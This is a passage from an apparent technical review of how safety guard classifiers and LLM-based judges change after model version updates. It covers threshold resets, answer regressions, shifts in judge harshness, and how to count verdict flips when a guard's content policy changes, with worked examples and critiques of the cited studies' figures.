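A team can decide whether a reset is necessary by counting how many stored prompts cross the old threshold after the update. This method identified 93.6% of the damaged cases and cleared 88.6% of the undamaged ones across the layers of the first group's models. A rule based on AUROC identified only 1.9% of the damaged cases.

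### Simulated drift and real updates

An earlier study of classifiers that read another model's output had more alarming results. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained toxicity classifiers on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. They imitated an update to the language model by disturbing the embeddings, mostly with random noise, without updating the model itself. AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and most errors had a confidence above 0.8, so monitoring confidence would not have revealed the failure.

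Sahoo and colleagues describe noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 as turning the embedding by about 1°, but their formula implies a much larger turn. The embedding has length 1 and 896 dimensions, so independent noise of 0.02 in each dimension has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60 and turns the embedding by about 31°. The experiment therefore shows that a very large random disturbance destroys the classifier. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may produce a different kind of drift.

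In Shire and Kim's real updates, classifiers ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, and the main problem was usually the threshold. A threshold is easier to fix than a ranking because a team can reset it without retraining the classifier. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining after every update, which seems excessive when AUROC has barely moved and a reset restores both error rates. Their advice to test on labelled data after each update is still sound, because a team can't tell from a reset alone how many harmful items the classifier now misses.

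### Which answers get worse

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for ways to predict which questions a model will answer correctly before an update but incorrectly after it. They studied five updates of open language models, including Llama 3 to 3.1 and Gemma 1.1 to 2, on multiple-choice exams, mathematics and programming.

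Answers the old model was less confident in were more likely to go from right to wrong after an update, but how much more likely depended on the task. On one multiple-choice exam, the old model had been less confident in a spoiled answer than in a preserved one 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update. On HumanEval, a programming test, the range was 44% to 64%, where 50% is chance. The corresponding figure for reward models after 4-bit rounding was 92.7%. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and Sheng and Lu counted only changes from right to wrong, but it suggests that updates spoil confident answers more often than quantisation does. Writing a single label, as a guard does, is closer to answering a multiple-choice question than to writing a program of many lines.

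The new model's confidence was the best signal on multiple-choice questions, but mainly when Sheng and Lu considered only the questions that the old model had answered correctly. On the same exam, it ranked spoiled answers correctly 82% to 85% of the time within that group, but only 59% to 63% of the time among all questions, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both models get wrong. A team without labels would have to work with all questions. On programming tasks, comparing the probabilities that the two models assigned to the same answer often helped, but no signal was best for every task and update.

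They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the one clear success, moving from Gemma 1.1 to 2 on HumanEval, this raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three of the benchmark's 164 problems. Routing works better after quantisation because the team wants the original's answer every time. After an update, returning requests to the old model also loses some of the new model's improvements, so the method helps only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

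### Language models that act as judges

Some studies of version updates use language models that grade texts, which is closer to a guard's work than writing programs is. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* has successive versions of several models grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. It keeps the instructions the same and compares the models' grades with human ones.

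Updating from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B turned 6.7% of grades from right to wrong, and moving back turned 21.8% from right to wrong. The paper describes the second figure as a share of the newer model's correct grades, but both figures make sense only as shares of all grades. The 15.1-point difference between them is consistent with the rise in exact agreement with the human graders, from about 23% for Llama 3 to between 36% and 41% for Llama 3.1. As a share of the grades that were right before each change, the losses are about 29% for the update and more than half for the move back.

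The two figures are the negative and positive flips of a single upgrade, so the upgrade changed at least 28.5% of all grades. The paper instead treats the larger loss as a warning against returning to older, cheaper models.

An update can help or hurt depending on the model's instructions. Updating from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini spoiled 28.0% of grades when the model graded each passage directly, and exact agreement fell by about 20 points. When the model first checked whether the passage answered a list of questions, the same update spoiled 11.5% of grades and agreement rose slightly. A guard's accuracy might likewise depend on whether its prompt still suits the new model.

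The smallest reported loss was 2.3%, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, and part of it may be run-to-run noise. The researchers repeated the Gemini runs three times but report only that total agreement hardly varied, which doesn't show how much loss noise alone would produce.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured a different effect, the average harshness of a judge. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Twelve language models graded 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each. Five pairs of models each consisted of a model and its updated version.

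| Update | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and two successive updates of Claude Sonnet moved scores in opposite directions. From Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, while the average score fell by 133 points. Correlation doesn't reflect this fall because it measures only whether better essays tend to get higher scores. With a fixed pass mark, many more students would have failed.

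In four of the five updates, agreement with human graders changed along with harshness, according to a measure that takes the size of errors into account. This contradicts Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which harshness changes but agreement stays the same.

A small fixed test can still catch most of these changes. Sunkavalli calculated that scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift would take about 100 essays. A guard's verdict contains less information than a score out of 1,000, so a team testing a guard would need to compare its scores or use many more items.

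The comparison also requires outputs from the old version. During the study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4, which had finished the Brazilian essays but not a second set in English. A team using a hosted guard should therefore save the current version's scores on its test set before an update.

### Flips that a new policy intends

Every count of right and wrong flips so far has used one set of labels. But a new version of a guard may also follow a new policy, under which a previously acceptable message is forbidden. Shire and Kim left successive releases of Llama Guard out of their main comparisons because the list of hazards had changed along with the model.

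When a policy changes, some flips are intended, but the old labels would count them as errors. If the policy newly forbids some content, a flip from safe to unsafe on that content would count as a new false alarm. If it newly permits some content, a flip from unsafe to safe on that content would count as a new miss.

1. Before looking at any flips, write down which kinds of content the new policy treats differently. Otherwise it is tempting to explain an embarrassing flip as intended.
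2. Match the old hazard categories to the new ones. If the developer only renamed or merged categories, a change of category is not a change of judgement.
3. Have people label each flipped item under both policies, without knowing which guard gave which verdict. Also relabel the unflipped items in the affected categories.
4. Count the items whose label changed separately from those whose label stayed the same.

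In the running example, suppose the new policy forbids 100 of the 9,000 items that the old one treated as harmless. The modified guard newly flags 40 of them and stops flagging 5. Both guards flag another 10, and both pass the remaining 45. Relabelling changes the four counts:

| | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| New misses | 60 | 65 |
| Recovered catches | 20 | 60 |
| New false alarms | 50 | 10 |
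| Cleared false alarms | 90 | 85 |

Improvements rise from 110 to 145 and errors fall from 110 to 75, mostly because of the 40 intended flips.

Scoring only against the new labels would hide the original problem. Under those labels there are 65 new misses and 60 recovered catches, and the McNemar test shows no significant difference between the two counts (p = 0.72). But on the 1,000 items that are harmful under both policies, the miss rate still rises from 10% to 14%. The overall test misses this because gains on newly forbidden content offset the losses elsewhere.

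Relabelling only the flipped items would miss some failures to follow the new policy. The modified guard passes 50 of the 100 newly forbidden items, but the original passed 45 of those too, so they don't count as churn.

Some guards read their policy from the prompt, so a team can also run the original model with the new policy text. The difference between the original model's verdicts under the old and new text shows the effect of the policy change, and the difference between the two models' verdicts under the new text shows the effect of the new weights.
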